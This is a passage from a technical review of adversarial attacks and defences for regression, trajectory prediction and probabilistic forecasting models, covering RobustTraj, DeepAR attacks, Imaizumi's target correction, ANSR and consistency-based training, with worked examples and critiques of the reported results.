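Cao and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits. They cut each picture into four quadrants and trained CVAEs to generate the other three from the top-left one, the input X. They trained one model on clean quadrants, others on quadrants with "salt and pepper" noise (randomly placed black and white pixels), and others on quadrants altered by an attack. The model trained on clean quadrants generated digits that fitted the input quadrant. After training on attacked quadrants, the model generated the same digit for every input quadrant as long as the latent code stayed the same, so it was ignoring its input.

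To measure this, they trained a separate classifier that recognises digits with 99% accuracy. The CVAE drew ten completions for each of the 10,000 test pictures, and the classifier output its confidence that they showed the digit the quadrant came from. This confidence fell as the noise grew, and it fell faster with adversarial noise. An adversarial noise budget of 0.1 was enough to make the model ignore the quadrant.

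Heavy salt-and-pepper noise also made the model ignore its input, even though that noise comes from the same distribution throughout training. The collapse therefore doesn't require a shifting distribution, and destroying enough information in the input may be sufficient to cause it. The experiment used digits rather than driving data, so it shows that a CVAE can collapse but not how far a path predictor collapses in practice.

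### The full training objective

RobustTraj combines the deterministic attack with three other measures. It trains on the unaltered history alongside the altered one, which gives the model a fixed distribution to learn from. It also penalises the distance between the features of the two histories, which is a form of consistency target. Finally, it adds new training paths that a car could drive.

The new paths come from a bicycle model, a simple set of equations that computes a vehicle's motion from its steering and acceleration. For each vehicle in a scene, the program picks a direction at random (forward, backward, left or right) and searches for steering and acceleration that shift the path in that direction without causing a collision with other vehicles. It also limits how far the path can shift, to keep the vehicle in its lane.

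For each history, whether recorded or generated, the deterministic attack first finds δ. The training step then minimises

L_total(X + δ, Y) + L_total(X, Y) + β · ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

over the parameters of the network. Both of the first two terms use the same future Y, so RobustTraj keeps the recorded target. The weight β was 0.1 in the main experiments. Values from 0.1 to 10 gave nearly the same error under attack, between 3.76 and 3.80 metres for the small AgentFormer at a half-metre budget.

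### Results on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues tested RobustTraj on nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes. They used three models: AgentFormer, a smaller AgentFormer without road maps, and Social-GAN. AgentFormer is a CVAE built on a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other. The attacker could move each past position by up to 0.5 or 1 metre in each coordinate. Training used two PGD steps and testing used 20, beyond which more steps did not strengthen the attack. The score was the ADE of the best of five predicted paths.

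They compared RobustTraj with standard adversarial training and with earlier defences from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which combine extra training data, smoothing and detection of suspicious histories. The table gives the ADE under attack in metres. For the earlier defences, each row shows only the best result.

| Model | Budget | No defence | Standard adversarial training | Best earlier defence | RobustTraj |
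|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 0.5 m | 5.09 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.73 |
| AgentFormer | 1 m | 8.57 | 6.81 | 6.62 | 2.86 |
| Small AgentFormer | 0.5 m | 6.86 | 5.44 | 4.96 | 3.69 |
| Small AgentFormer | 1 m | 11.53 | 9.20 | 8.50 | 3.82 |
| Social-GAN | 0.5 m | 10.52 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 5.20 |
| Social-GAN | 1 m | 20.15 | 14.63 | 16.14 | 6.94 |

The paper's headline improvement of 46% is the fall from 5.09 to 2.73 metres in the first row, with slightly worse performance on unaltered inputs. At the one-metre budget, the same calculation gives 67%. For AgentFormer at one metre, the paper also reports 45% better robustness than the best earlier defence, but its own figures (6.62 and 2.86) give 57%.

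The ablations add the parts one at a time to the small AgentFormer. At the one-metre budget, training with the deterministic attack alone gives an ADE under attack of 4.35 metres. The feature penalty lowers this to 4.28, the clean-data loss to 3.83 and the generated paths to 3.82. The deterministic attack accounts for about nine-tenths of the total gain over standard adversarial training, and the other parts matter mainly for accuracy on unaltered inputs.

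These tests allow histories that no car could drive, because they limit only the distance from the original positions. Cao and colleagues also tried an attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues that respects physical limits, and it did much less damage. With a one-metre budget, it raised the undefended AgentFormer's ADE only to 3.34 metres. The ADE was higher with standard adversarial training, at 3.52 metres, and lower with RobustTraj, at 2.21 metres.

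### The planner test

A wrong prediction matters only if it changes how the self-driving car behaves. Cao and colleagues therefore connected AgentFormer to a planner that chooses the car's path and speed by model predictive control, which means repeatedly planning a short way ahead. The attacker's path had to mislead the predictor over several consecutive frames, so the attack added up the prediction errors across those frames.

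The undefended model led to ten collisions under attack, and RobustTraj avoided all ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the ten cases were a random sample of dangerous situations, a model with a true collision rate of 26% would still avoid all ten collisions about one time in twenty. The evidence is also limited because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements instead of reacting to the self-driving car.

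Cao and colleagues write that RobustTraj eliminated both collisions and off-road driving, but the planner test counts only collisions. Their off-road rate measures how often predicted paths leave the road, not how often a car does. For AgentFormer at the one-metre budget, that rate fell from 0.30 to 0.07.

### Attacks on a forecast distribution

Forecasters of electricity use or share prices often predict a distribution too, and users take the figure they need from it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked models like DeepAR, a widely used forecaster. DeepAR uses past values to compute the mean and spread of a bell curve for the next value, draws a value from that curve, feeds it back in and repeats. Many runs give a sample of possible futures.

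The attacker chooses a statistic χ of the future series, such as the share price in ten days or whether the price will rise by 5% at some point before then. The goal is to move its expected value to a target t with a small change to the past:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · distance( E[χ(Y)], t )

The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters relative to keeping δ small, and the attacker tries several values of c to stay within the budget. An expected value reflects every sample, so the attacker does not have to work around the minimum in the best-of-K error.

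The gradient still has to pass through random draws, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it. The score-function estimator holds the forecaster's draws fixed, computes how a change in the input would alter the probability of each sampled future, and weights the results by χ. The reparametrisation estimator writes each draw as y = μ + ση, where η is random noise that does not depend on the input. With η fixed, y is an ordinary function of the input that backpropagation can differentiate.

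A simple example shows how much the two estimators can differ. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and χ is the forecast value itself. The derivative of χ's expected value with respect to the mean is then 1. Reparametrisation gives exactly 1 from a single draw. The score-function estimator gives 10η + η², where η is the draw's standard normal noise. This averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 10, so it takes around 10,000 draws to reduce the error to 0.1.

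The forecaster for companies in the S&P 500 share index took 241 daily prices as input and predicted the next ten. Dang-Nhu and colleagues turned the forecast into three classes: "buy" if the confidence interval for the expected return lay above a threshold, "sell" if it lay below, and "uncertain" otherwise. This gave the attacker a decision boundary to cross, as in classification. The reparametrisation attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack with a budget of 0.1, which is equivalent to changing one price by 10% or a hundred prices by 1%. A budget of 0.016 was enough to make a trading strategy lose money.

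For household electricity, the attack used a week of hourly readings to try to move the model's forecast for the 18th hour of the next day up or down by 50%. With a budget of 1, it lowered the forecast by at least 20% for about 70% of the series.

RobustTraj discards the random draws, while the reparametrisation attack keeps them but freezes the noise. A CVAE's latent code can also be written as μ + ση, so an attacker could average the gradient over many frozen draws of η. Cao and colleagues compared their mean-code attack with the latent and context attacks but not with this alternative, which might have worked as well.

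### Defending a forecast distribution

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, define robustness for the whole distribution instead of one statistic. A forecaster is robust at an input if small changes to that input move its forecast for each future step by less than a set amount in Wasserstein distance. For single numbers, this distance is the average gap between matching quantiles:

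W₁(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ | F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u) | du

F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of the forecast μ lies, and G⁻¹(u) is the same for ν. The distance is 3 megawatts if an attack raises the entire forecast by 3 megawatts, or if it widens the forecast so that the quantiles move up or down by an average of 3 megawatts, even if the mean stays the same.

This choice protects even when the defender doesn't know which statistic an attacker will target. If a statistic changes by at most L for each unit of change in the outcome, its expected value can change by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. This guarantee does not cover every statistic that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked. An indicator of whether a price crosses a threshold jumps from 0 to 1, so no such L exists. The definition also treats each future step separately, so the guarantee does not cover the highest price over ten days, which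 depends on how the steps move together.

The definition does not always require the forecast to stay the same. Yoon and colleagues write the requirement as

f(T_X(x)) ≈ T_Y(f(x))

where T_X is a change to the input and T_Y is the change that the output ought to undergo. For an attack on past values, T_Y does nothing. When a new observation arrives, T_Y moves the forecast along by one step, so today's forecast for Thursday should roughly agree with tomorrow's forecast for Thursday, even if someone has falsified tomorrow's reading.

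They trained DeepAR on inputs with random noise instead of using adversarial training, and in some versions also smoothed its forecasts. The noise added to each past value had a standard deviation of 10% of that value's size. Training with noise alone usually reduced the error under attack considerably, whatever the size of the attack. Adding smoothing sometimes helped further against large attacks.

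*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* uses a min-max defence in which a second network learns a probability distribution over attacks. Random draws determine which series the attack alters and by how much, and these draws are reparametrised so that gradients can pass through them. The attacking network maximises the expected squared error of sampled forecasts, while the forecaster maximises the probability it assigns to the recorded future. The forecaster may therefore respond to an attack by widening its forecast distribution as well as by shifting it.

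The scores below measure how far the forecast's quantiles are from the recorded values, and lower is better. When the attacker could alter up to seven road-traffic series, the min-max defence lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.18, while smoothing lowered it only to 0.35. On electricity data with a randomised attack, the min-max defence lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.62 when the attacker could alter up to seven series, but raised it from 0.72 to 0.81 when the attacker could alter up to three.

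### Diffusion and transformer predictors

Diffusion predictors start from random noise and turn it into a path over many small steps, each of which may add new noise. Replacing one latent code with its mean removes the randomness in a CVAE, but would not always do so here. The choice of target is also less clear. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which studies diffusion models that generate data rather than predict paths, points out that these models learn by regression and so do not fit the usual formula with a separate label. It minimises the worst value of ℓ(x + δ), a loss that depends only on the altered example, so there is no recorded answer to hold fixed.

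In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested four pedestrian predictors, including AgentFormer and a diffusion model called MID. They used randomized smoothing, which can guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size pushes a prediction past a chosen error limit. They distinguish between a guarantee for the best of K paths and a guarantee for nearly all the paths a model might produce. For one pedestrian, they could guarantee that MID's paths stay within 2 metres of the recorded path on average for any change up to 0.73 metres. For AgentFormer, they could guarantee nothing with a 2-metre limit, and needed a 5-metre limit to cover changes up to 0.70 metres.

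An example with one pedestrian isn't enough to tell which model is safer. The difference between the guarantees still matters for a best-of-K model, because its training encourages guesses in different directions, so some will be far from the recorded path even without an attack. A best-of-K score counts only the guess closest to the recorded path, but a planner that considers every predicted path might brake because of one of the distant guesses.

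*STEP* (2025) attacked four other path predictors, including the transformer model Wayformer. Wayformer and two of the others lost less accuracy under attack when trained on Argoverse 2, a large and varied dataset, than when trained on rounD, a smaller set of roundabout recordings. More varied data may therefore provide some of the protection researchers seek from adversarial training. Architecture also seems to matter, since the fourth predictor, ADAPT, was less sensitive to small perturbations than the rest.

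Defences have received less attention than attacks. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes research on defending path predictors as very limited. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) tested time-series foundation models, large models trained on many kinds of series, and found that small perturbations can make their forecasts much worse or steer them to values the attacker has chosen. It leaves adversarial training of these models to future work.

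## The objection that the right answer changes when the input changes

Standard adversarial training and RobustTraj both keep the recorded answer as the target, even when the change to the input is real and the true value has changed with it. Over many examples, the model learns to adjust its predictions too little when its inputs change.

### A worked example

Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let each recorded value y equal x plus noise, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model predicts ax, so the correct slope is a = 1. The attacker may move x by up to h = 0.1.

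By the closed form for linear models, the worst attack turns a residual r into one of size |r| + h|a|. Here the residual is (1 − a)x plus the noise. For slopes between 0 and 2 the noise decides its sign, so its size is 1 plus or minus (1 − a)x. Squaring the attacked residual and averaging over x and the noise gives the objective

(1 + ha)² + (1 − a)²/3

The first term falls as the slope falls, while the second is smallest at the correct slope. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (1 − 3h)/(1 + 3h²), which is about 0.68. More data cannot correct the slope, because the formula already averages over all possible records. With h = 0.01 the slope would be 0.97, and with h = 1/3 or more the model's output would not depend on its input.

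Without the noise, the objective becomes (1 − a)²/3 + h|a||1 − a| + h²a², and for h = 0.1 its minimum is at a = 1. The flattening therefore needs both noise and an attack. Noise leaves a residual of about 1 however good the slope is, and an attacker who knows the recorded value can always add to it. A lower slope reduces how much the attacker can add. Without noise, the correct slope leaves no residual before the attack, and lowering it increases the objective because the new residual adds more than the weaker attack removes.

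Whether the flatter model, with a slope of 0.68, is more robust depends on the measure. Its average squared error under attack is 1.17 against the noisy recorded values, compared with 1.21 for the correct slope. Its error is 0.06 against the true value at the original input, compared with 0.01 for the correct slope. So even if the right answer stays the same, as when someone falsifies the data, the flatter model is the wrong choice for anyone who cares more about predicting the true value than matching the noisy records.

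### A proof that more data may not help

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that more data does not always fix this kind of failure. For three or more records, there are a true function, a noise distribution, an input distribution and a budget for which adversarial training with recorded targets has, with probability at least one half, an average squared error above a fixed constant. The constant does not depend on the number of records or the design of the network, so the method is what statisticians call inconsistent.

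The proof builds one such case. Every input lies at one of two points, whose first coordinates are 0.3 and 0.7. The true function is −1 when the first coordinate is below 0.4 and +1 when it is above 0.6, with a straight line in between. The budget is 0.5, so an attacker can move the left-hand point anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and the right-hand point anywhere from 0.2 to 1. Both original points lie in the overlap. Anywhere in the overlap, the model faces some examples with a target near −1 and others with a target near +1, so it does best by answering about 0. Its squared error at both points is then about 1, whatever the number of records. (One step of the written proof uses true values of 0 and 1 instead, which changes the constant but not the conclusion.)

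The proof uses an extreme case, in which the budget is larger than the distance between the two points. A budget that large would defeat a classifier too, so although the proposition establishes that fixed targets can fail permanently, its proof doesn't isolate what is special about regression. The linear example does this better, because its budget is only a twentieth of the range of x and the slope is still wrong by a third.

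### Moving the target with the input

Imaizumi's remedy is to estimate the output at the altered point and train towards that estimate:

min over f of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over x′ within h of Xᵢ of ( Ŷ(x′) − f(x′) )²

Here n is the number of records, and Ŷ(x′) is the estimate of the true output at x′. A simple way to estimate it is the nearest-neighbour method, which averages the recorded values of the k training inputs closest to x′. If the attack enlarges a house, the target becomes the average price of the k recorded houses most like the enlarged one. The attacker still looks for the input where the model is most wrong, but no longer gains when the model's prediction changes correctly with the input.

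In the linear example, a perfect estimate would be Ŷ(x′) = x′, and the correct slope would bring the objective to zero. Averaging over neighbours also removes much of the noise. For example, the average of 100 values with noise of ±1 is typically off by about 0.1. The correction therefore both moves the target with the input and reduces the target's noise. In the linear example, removing the noise would have been enough to give the correct slope, even with a fixed target.

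Imaizumi's two main theorems about the corrected method concern the largest error anywhere in the range of inputs. The largest error matters more here than the average because an attacker looks for the worst point. If a model is within e of the true function everywhere, an attack can move its output by no more than the change in the true function plus 2e.

The consistency theorem states that this largest error shrinks to zero as the number of records grows, for networks of suitable size. It has three main assumptions:

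- The true function is continuous.
- The inputs have a probability density that stays above some positive constant over the whole range, so that there are no empty regions.
- The estimate Ŷ is continuous, and its own largest error shrinks to zero.

The rate theorem also assumes that the true function has a smoothness of s, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. If Ŷ is accurate enough, the expected square of the largest error then shrinks in proportion to

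n^(−2s/(2s+d))

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions that smooth. Nearest-neighbour averages suffice for s up to 1, although they strictly break the continuity requirement, because the average jumps whenever one neighbour replaces another. For smoother functions Imaizumi suggests a Bayesian fit of spline curves.

The theorems depend heavily on the third assumption. They show how to turn an estimate that is already accurate everywhere into a network that is accurate everywhere, which ordinary least-squares training does not guarantee for deep networks, but they don't show how to obtain that estimate. The density assumption also rules out the two-point case used in the inconsistency proof, so the theorems don't show that the correction would work in that case.

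### Why many inputs make the target hard to estimate

Neighbours are only useful if they are close, and with many inputs even the nearest record tends to be far away. If s = 1 and we ignore the logarithmic factors, halving the squared error takes about three times as many records with one input and 64 times as many with ten. A car's history of 20 positions with two coordinates each has 40 inputs, so halving the error would take about two million times as many records.

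Smaller budgets weaken the guarantee further. Imaizumi's bound multiplies the squared error of Ŷ by h^(−2d), where h is the budget and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the budget raises that term by a factor of about a million. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem offers little reassurance about problems of realistic size.

The density assumption is also hard to meet. Most combinations of 20 positions do not form a path that any car could drive, and most combinations of pixel values do not form a picture. Real data may lie close to a much simpler set, which would make neighbours more informative than the number of input variables suggests. However, an attack that moves an input away from this set leaves it with no nearby data for comparison.

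Imaizumi ran simulations on three artificial functions with one, two and seven inputs. The networks trained on 400 to 1,600 records with a budget of 0.125, and the correction averaged three neighbours. In nearly all cases, the largest error of the corrected model fell steadily as the number of records grew. Least squares improved more slowly or not at all. Adversarial training sometimes did as well without the correction as with it. Imaizumi infers from this that the size of the bias depends on the shape of the true function. The simulations measured errors on unaltered inputs, so they test the bias but not the protection against attacks.

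### Penalising only unreasonable changes

Nguyen and Raff use neighbouring records to decide how far the output may move before the model incurs a penalty, rather than to estimate the right answer. They call the method Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR).

They begin with a simpler penalty, the average of ℓ( f(x) − f(x + Δ) ) over random changes Δ to the input. This penalises every change in the output, so it would also make a model too flat. Ideally there would be no penalty as long as the model's output changes no more than the true function does. Nobody knows the true function, so Nguyen and Raff substitute the difference between a recorded value yᵢ and the value yᵢ⁽¹⁾ of its nearest neighbour in the training data:

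Ω = E over Δ with ‖Δ‖ < β‖xᵢ − xᵢ⁽¹⁾‖ of ℓ( Δyᵢ · 1[ |Δyᵢ| > |yᵢ − yᵢ⁽¹⁾| ] )

Here Δyᵢ is the change in the model's output, f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + Δ). The factor 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The random changes can be up to β times the distance to the nearest neighbour, so they are smaller where the data are dense. Training minimises the ordinary loss ℓ(y − f(x)) plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

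Suppose a house sold for $300,000 and the most similar house in the data sold for $310,000. The limit is the $10,000 difference. If a random change to the input moves the model's valuation by $8,000, there is no penalty, but if it moves the valuation by $15,000, the penalty applies to the full $15,000, not just the $5,000 above the limit.

A single neighbour gives a noisy estimate of how much the output should change. In the linear example with many records, two neighbours have nearly the same x, but their recorded values differ by about 0 or about 2 with equal probability. The allowed change in the output would then be almost zero for half the records and as large as the entire range of the true function for the other half.

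ANSR draws 100 random changes for each record instead of searching for the worst one, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that an average over random changes may not cover the region where adversarial examples lie.

### How ANSR performed under attack

They tested it on six targets from five data sets, using networks with one hidden layer. Besides the Boston house prices, the targets were:

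- the number of murders in American communities
- the position in the body of a slice from a CT scan
- a risk score between 0 and 1 for computer programs that may be malicious
- the wear of the compressor and of the turbine in a ship's engine, which came from a simulator

The comparison methods included the pseudo-Huber loss, a close relative of smooth-L1, and gradient regularisation, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs and so approximates standard adversarial training for small budgets. The attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.1 for each feature. Nguyen and Raff tuned each defence to minimise the error under this attack, and trained every network six times. The table gives the mean squared error under attack.

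| Target | No defence | Pseudo-Huber | Gradient regularisation | ANSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 48.9 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Murders | 2,010 | 354 | 1,910 | 287 |
| CT slice position | 522 | 545 | 376 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.322 | 0.287 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
| Compressor wear | 0.0173 | 0.0144 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
| Turbine wear | 0.0132 | 0.0154 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 |

ANSR had the lowest error on five of the six targets, but only some of these differences are convincing. On turbine wear, its advantage over no defence was 0.0005, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.0045. The sevenfold improvement on murders mostly reflects a better fit, since the undefended network was nearly as inaccurate without an attack. The evidence is clearer for house prices and CT slices, where ANSR's errors were about 50% and 40% lower than with no defence.

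The exception is malware, where gradient regularisation worked best with a penalty of 2.9, which is 29 times the theoretical strength for a budget of 0.1. ANSR's error of 0.251 is no better than always predicting 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25 on a score between 0 and 1. Making the model much flatter was the better defence for this target, at least against this attack.

Combining all three defences lowered the error to 270 on CT slices and 0.0119 on turbine wear. On malware the combination reached 0.194, still worse than gradient regularisation alone.

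These results support the case against fixed targets only indirectly. Nguyen and Raff did not test standard adversarial training, so their experiment cannot show whether allowing for changes in the output works better than training on the worst attack with the recorded value as the target. The test also scores every prediction against the recorded value. If the true value changes with the input, this scoring favours models whose predictions barely change.

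### The reply that small budgets do little harm

A defender of fixed targets can answer that the bias hardly matters if the budget is small enough. In the linear example, the slope is too low by about 3h, so a tiny budget causes a tiny error. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo (2024) worked out how small the budget has to be for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

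They let the budget shrink as the number of records n grows. If it shrinks faster than 1/√n, the bias eventually becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of records. If it shrinks at exactly 1/√n, the two are comparable, and if it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates. Their assumptions rule out noise-free data, which is consistent with the linear example, where the bias vanished along with the noise.

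In the linear example, the sampling error of the ordinary least squares slope is about √(3/n) for n records. A budget of 0.1 lowers the slope by 0.32, and this bias exceeds the sampling error once there are about 30 records. With a budget of 0.01, it takes about 3,300 records.

The reply is therefore strongest for small data sets. More training data does not shrink the attacker's budget, so a car can still move a metre to the side however many journeys the training set contains. With a fixed budget and noisy records, adding data keeps reducing the sampling error but does not reduce the bias.

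Budgets of about 1/√n are still useful. They are close to those Ribeiro and colleagues recommend for accurate prediction, and Xie and Huo show that training with an ℓ∞ budget of this order can set the weights of irrelevant features to exactly zero. To reduce the bias, Xie and Huo propose first fitting the model without an attack, then using the result to adjust how much the attacker may change each feature. They prove that the adjusted method is unbiased in the limit if the budget shrinks faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n.

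### What to predict when the input may be false

If an attacker has falsified the input, the right answer is still the true value at the original input, but the model cannot see that input. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, derived the best prediction for this case. When the model receives x′, the original input could be any point from which the attacker could have reached x′. To keep the largest possible error as small as possible, the model should predict

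f*(x′) = ½ · ( highest f + lowest f among those points )

where f is the true function. In the linear example this midpoint is x′ itself, except near the ends of the range, so the slope should again be 1. For a V-shaped function, f(x) = |x|, and a budget of 0.1, the true values within reach of x′ = 0 run from 0 to 0.1, and the best prediction there is 0.05 instead of 0.

In Imaizumi's two-point case, the values within reach of either point run from −1 to +1, so the formula gives their midpoint, 0. Adversarial training with recorded targets learns almost exactly this output. An output of 0 minimizes the largest error when inputs are expected to be falsified, but it is a permanent failure for someone who wants the true function on unaltered inputs.

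The two goals conflict less than this case suggests. The true value at x′ lies between the highest and lowest values within reach, so it differs from the right answer by at most the distance between them. The midpoint's largest error is half that distance. A model that follows the true function is therefore exactly right when the change is real, and when the change is false, its largest error is at most twice the best model's.

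Peng and Yang use the formula to build a defence that needs no adversarial training. They fit an ordinary model, then predict the midpoint of its highest and lowest outputs within the budget. In a simulation with 200 records of a cone-shaped function, this reduced the largest error under attack from 0.0273 to 0.0221, while a ridge penalty, which they describe as an approximation of adversarial training, reduced it only to 0.0271. The midpoint method requires knowing the budget in advance, and searching for the highest and lowest outputs would be harder for a large network than for a function of two inputs.

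In their later work, Peng and Yang ask how well any method could do under attack, measuring errors against the true value at the original input. For squared error and an attack of size r, the best achievable error is of the order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The first term is the damage from the attack, which more data cannot remove. The second is the usual error in estimating a function from limited data. The attack affects the overall rate only once the first term exceeds the second. For s = 1, this happens at a budget of about n^(−1/(2+d)), ignoring constant factors. With 1,000 records and inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.1 for one input and 0.56 for ten. Xie and Huo's threshold of 1/√n would be about 0.03. It is lower because the error in estimating a linear model is much smaller than for an arbitrary function, so a smaller bias is enough to exceed it.

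Peng and Yang reach the optimal rate by fitting local polynomials, each to the records in a neighbourhood at least as wide as the attack. They also explain why a small average error does not guarantee a small error under attack. A model could be badly wrong at a huge number of isolated, evenly spaced points and still have an average error of zero, because a random input almost never lands on one. An attacker with even a tiny budget could always move the input to the nearest such point.

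They leave open whether adversarial training also attains the optimal rate. Even if it does, its error could exceed the optimum by a constant factor. In the linear example with unlimited data, the squared error under attack, measured against the true value, shrinks in proportion to h² for both the flattened slope and the correct slope, but for small budgets the flattened slope's error is six to seven times as large.

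## Using the model's own undisturbed output as the target

A consistency target is the model's own output on the unaltered input, and training moves the output on the altered input towards it. This target doesn't depend directly on recorded values, which contain noise, or require a good estimate of the true function, as a target that moves with the input does. Recorded values are still used, but only to make the model accurate on ordinary inputs. RobustTraj's feature penalty uses a target of this kind alongside the recorded path.

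### A task loss plus a penalty on change

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, give a general form of the objective:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + λ · max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of D( f(x′), f(xᵢ) ) ]

The task loss ℓ compares the output on the unaltered input with the recorded value. D is a distance between the outputs on the altered and unaltered inputs, and λ sets the weight of D. Jiang and colleagues use the squared difference as D for regression and the sum of the KL divergences in both directions for classification. TRADES also combines a task loss with a penalty on changes in the output, so the general form extends TRADES to models without classes.

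A KL divergence also suits a forecaster that predicts a distribution. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ on the original input, and μ′ and σ′ on the altered one, the divergence is

KL = log(σ′/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ′)² ) / (2σ′²) − ½

When the two standard deviations are equal, the KL divergence reduces to (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), the squared difference between the means scaled by the forecast's uncertainty. An attack that moves a demand forecast by 100 megawatts then gives a divergence of 0.5 if σ is 100 megawatts and 50 if σ is 10. The divergence also increases when an attack changes only the spread. Doubling σ without moving the mean gives about 0.32, while the squared difference between the means is zero.

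For a linear model with weights w, the largest change in the output is ε‖w‖*, so the penalty is λε²‖w‖*². With a Euclidean budget, this is the ridge regression penalty. Standard adversarial training has the additional term 2ε‖w‖*|r|, which grows with the residual r and therefore with the noise in the recorded values.

Losing that term makes a large difference in the linear example from the previous section, where the true slope is 1, the noise is +1 or −1 and the budget h is 0.1. The consistency objective is

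1 + (1 − a)²/3 + λh²a²

and its minimum is at a = 1/(1 + 3λh²). With λ = 1 the slope is 0.97, compared with 0.68 for standard adversarial training. Noise no longer affects the result, but removing the noise no longer helps either. On noise-free data the consistency objective still gives 0.97, while standard adversarial training finds the correct slope.

### Virtual adversarial training

In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) used a consistency target to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially when few examples have labels. They reasoned that most natural systems respond smoothly to their inputs, so a model should too. Adding random noise during training smooths a model equally in all directions, which can leave it very sensitive to changes in a few of them. Virtual adversarial training instead smooths the model in the direction where its output changes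 most.

The "virtual" label is the probability distribution that the model currently predicts for the unaltered input. The training step treats this distribution as a constant and computes gradients only through the output on the altered input. Like the TRADES penalty, this penalty can use unlabeled inputs.

Finding the direction of greatest change takes some care. As in TRADES, the gradient of D is zero at the unaltered input, so Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. For a small change r,

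D ≈ ½ · rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D with respect to r. Among all changes of a given length, the one that raises this expression most lies along H's dominant eigenvector, the direction in which D curves upwards most steeply. H is too large to compute for most networks, so they approximate this direction by power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Move the input a tiny distance along u (they used 0.000001) and compute the gradient of D there by backpropagation. This gradient is approximately a multiple of Hu.
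3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new u.
4. After one or more repetitions, multiply u by ε.

Each repetition multiplies the direction by H, which stretches its component along the dominant eigenvector more than the others. In the paper's experiments, one repetition was enough, and training took at most three times the usual computation.

One repetition should also suffice for regression with a single output. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, the squared difference is about (gᵀr)² and H = 2ggᵀ, so multiplying almost any direction by H gives a multiple of g. In the earlier linear model with weights (1, −2), a change of 0.1 along the first feature moves the prediction by 0.1. One repetition turns that direction to (0.45, −0.89), and a change of the same length then moves the prediction by 0.22, the most that a Euclidean budget of 0.1 allows. A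 path or a forecast of many steps has several outputs, so it may need more repetitions.

Miyato and colleagues tested only classifiers. With 100 labelled digits for training, their method misclassified 1.36% of ordinary test digits, compared with 6.81% when the changes to the training inputs were random. Those figures support choosing the direction of the changes adversarially, but they do not measure protection against an attacker.

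### Training on inputs that nobody has labelled

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues turned the idea into a defence. Much as Zhang, Xing and colleagues did for TRADES, they split a classifier's error under attack into its error on ordinary inputs and a "smoothness loss", which measures how much an attack changes the prediction. The smoothness loss requires no labels, and it accounted for most of the error under attack in Mądry and colleagues' classifier.

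A similar split holds for regression with absolute error:

|y − f(x′)| ≤ |y − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)|

Only the first term on the right contains the recorded value y, so a trainer can reduce the second term on any number of unlabelled inputs.

Uesato and colleagues tried two targets for unlabelled images. The online target is the model's current output on the unaltered image, as in virtual adversarial training, but they search for the worst change with a multi-step PGD attack. The fixed target is a pseudo-label from a separate base classifier, which they first train on the labelled images without attacks. Standard adversarial training then uses these pseudo-labels as real labels.

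Using both targets together worked best. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the classifier reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Labelling all the images would have raised this only to 55.5%, while the best method that used the 4,000 labelled images alone reached 32.5%. On photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labels, accuracy was 84.4% using both targets, 86.2% with all the images labelled, and 66.0% for the best method that used the labelled images alone.

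The unlabelled images have to resemble the labelled ones. Adding 200,000 images from web searches raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack to 53.35%, compared with 52.58% for TRADES with the same type of network. Adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99%, probably because more of those images fell outside the ten classes. The best classifiers have since passed 75% under a different strong attack.

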